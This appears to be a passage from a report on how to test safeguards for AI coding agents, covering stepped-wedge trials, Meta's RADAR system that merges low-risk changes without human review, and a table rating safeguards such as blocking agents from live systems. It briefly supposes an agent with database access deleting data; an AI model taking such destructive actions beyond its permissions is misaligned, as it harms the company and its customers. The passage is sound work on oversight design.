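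### Starting teams in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the safeguard, starting at a randomly assigned time. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes the design as especially relevant when researchers expect an intervention to do more good than harm, or when an organisation cannot introduce it everywhere at once.

| Teams | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
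|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

Reading down the table's month 3 column compares groups A and B, which have the safeguard, with C and D, which do not. Reading across the row for group C compares its months before and after it starts using the safeguard. If a better coding model comes out in month 4 and reduces defects in every group, the improvement will look like an effect of the safeguard when reading across, but not when reading down.

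Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, note that most analyses combine the two comparisons and adjust for time. They recommend relying mainly on the periods when some groups have the intervention and others don't, which here means months 2 to 4. Researchers can still follow each change for 90 days after the rollout ends, as long as they count its defects in the month the team merged it.

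Software teams already introduce many tools in stages. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) proposes a baseline period of 8 to 12 weeks, then a rollout over 6 to 12 weeks, team by team where possible. Randomizing the order of the teams would add little work and prevent the keenest teams from all starting first.

Hargreaves and colleagues warn that keeping to a random order can be hard, and that the design does not resolve ethical objections. If researchers are already sure that an intervention works, they cannot justify making some groups wait for it just to measure its effect. But if the organisation would have introduced it in stages anyway, the trial does not make anyone wait longer.

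### Whether to wait for the evidence

People who want to test a safeguard before adopting it worry most about false assurance. A useless check can do harm if people relax because of it, as the Finnish pairing teams may have done. A tool can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Meta built its patch tool to save time, but reviewers spent more time when they used it. Testing may also become harder after adoption. METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI, and a company that has made second review compulsory may also struggle to find a manager willing to switch it off.

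The case for adopting first is that waiting also does harm. If a safeguard would prevent one escaped defect per 100 changes, a company that merges 10,000 changes a month lets through 100 avoidable defects each month it waits. Some safeguards also work so directly that a trial would add little. For example, an agent with no route to the live database cannot delete anything from it. Hardly any company could run a trial with 235,000 changes in each group, so insisting on one would keep almost all of them from adopting protection against the worst incidents.

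Meta's RADAR system is the best example of adopting first and monitoring carefully. It lets low-risk changes merge without human review if they satisfy fixed rules, meet a risk-score threshold and pass an AI review. Adams and colleagues report that it had merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta gradually relaxed the main risk threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. In one large class of automated changes, a change is eligible only if the set of instructions that generated it has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days.

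RADAR's changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Those figures are weak evidence about whether human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail. In the example of a risk score that catches 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, selection alone gives the flagged changes 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. They also asked experts to examine the incidents, and the experts did not think human reviewers would have caught any of them. The experts' judgement is more relevant evidence, though it was made in hindsight.

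Meta could have learned much more, with little disruption, by sending a random tenth of the eligible changes to human reviewers. The other nine tenths would have merged as quickly as before, and the company could have compared the two groups, which would have carried similar risk.

Some companies say they cannot randomise. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes random assignment as often infeasible because it would disrupt teams. It instead compares review times at a company with 300 engineers before and after the company introduced AI tools. Reviews became 31.8% faster. But by the paper's timeline, the AI reviewer was already running throughout the "pre-deployment" months, so the comparison cannot show the effect of introducing it. The same paper cites a controlled experiment on an AI review assistant with more than 200 engineers, and Meta ran its trials in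 a company with tens of thousands of engineers, so the difficulty can be overcome.

A third group doubts that trials are worth the trouble because the tools change before the results arrive. The MASAI trial, which tested version 1.7 of its AI, finished enrolling women in December 2022 and published its main outcome in January 2026. By then there was a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Software engineering tools change even faster. The trial of second review would take about five months including follow-up, and in that time the harnesses that Baltes and Treude mention would have had between 30 and 380 releases each. Meta gave a similar reason for not running trials of its later patch models. It wanted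 every engineer to have the improvement at once, and it could monitor all reviews and withdraw a model that caused trouble.

This objection is strongest for checks that are themselves AI models, but those are also the quickest to retest. A team can run a few hundred seeded faults through each new version in an afternoon. Second review and permission prompts depend mainly on human attention, which changes more slowly than AI models do, so evidence about them should stay valid longer.

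Even so, better agents could make a good result out of date. If agents improve until only 1% of changes have an escaped defect, a second reviewer who still catches a quarter of them will prevent one defect per 400 changes, and preventing each one will take 100 hours instead of 25. Researchers should therefore report both the share of defects that a safeguard prevents and the absolute number, so that teams can recalculate the benefit as agents change.

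### Sorting safeguards, and randomising the rollout

How long a team should wait depends on what the safeguard costs, how easily the team can undo it, and how bad the harm could be, so none of the three positions is right for every safeguard.

| Safeguard | Cost | Ease of reversal | Possible harm | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking agents from live systems | Low to moderate | Easy | Severe | Adopt now, then try to break it with seeded actions |
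| Safety rules in an instruction file | Very low | Easy | Can be severe | Adopt now, but do not rely on it until tested |
| AI reviewer that only comments | Low to moderate | Easy at first, harder once people rely on it | Mostly moderate | During a randomised rollout |
| Mandatory second review | High | Moderate | Varies with the code | Before requiring it everywhere |
| AI review instead of human review | Saves money | Hard once reviewers lose touch with the code | Can be severe | Before removing the human reviewer |

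Removing an existing safeguard requires stronger evidence than adding one that takes little effort. A team loses very little by adding an instruction that proves useless. But if AI review replaces human review and misses problems that people used to catch, customers are harmed, and the team may not notice for months.

Randomising the rollout looks like a good compromise, since it gives both sides most of what they want. How much the company loses by it depends on how fast it could otherwise have introduced the safeguard. In the trial of second review, 119 teams go without it for eight weeks and produce about 47,600 changes. If second review works as hoped, those teams let through 476 defects that it would have prevented, and if it doesn't work, they save 11,900 hours of reviewing. The company loses almost nothing by randomising the rollout of a tool that needs training or setup in each team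 and would have taken two months to introduce anyway.

The compromise also works only if the company is still willing to remove the safeguard. In a stepped rollout, every team may have the safeguard before the 90-day follow-up is complete, and by then the easiest decision is to leave it on. Before the rollout, the company should write down what result would make it remove the safeguard. It should also withhold the safeguard from the last group of teams until the first results are in.

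Small companies have too few teams for a trial that assigns whole teams. With 20 teams and 400 changes from each, such a trial could reliably detect a fall in escaped defects only if the rate dropped from 4% to about 1% or lower. Assigning individual changes would let the same company detect a drop to about 2.9%, but the two groups might affect each other. Pooling teams with other companies would be better still.

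Randomising a safeguard is hardest to defend when the harm is severe and the mechanism is obvious. For example, a company should not leave half of its agents with access to the live payment database to measure how often they delete data. It should block access for all agents on the first day and randomise something it is unsure about, such as whether developers working behind that block still need to approve each command.
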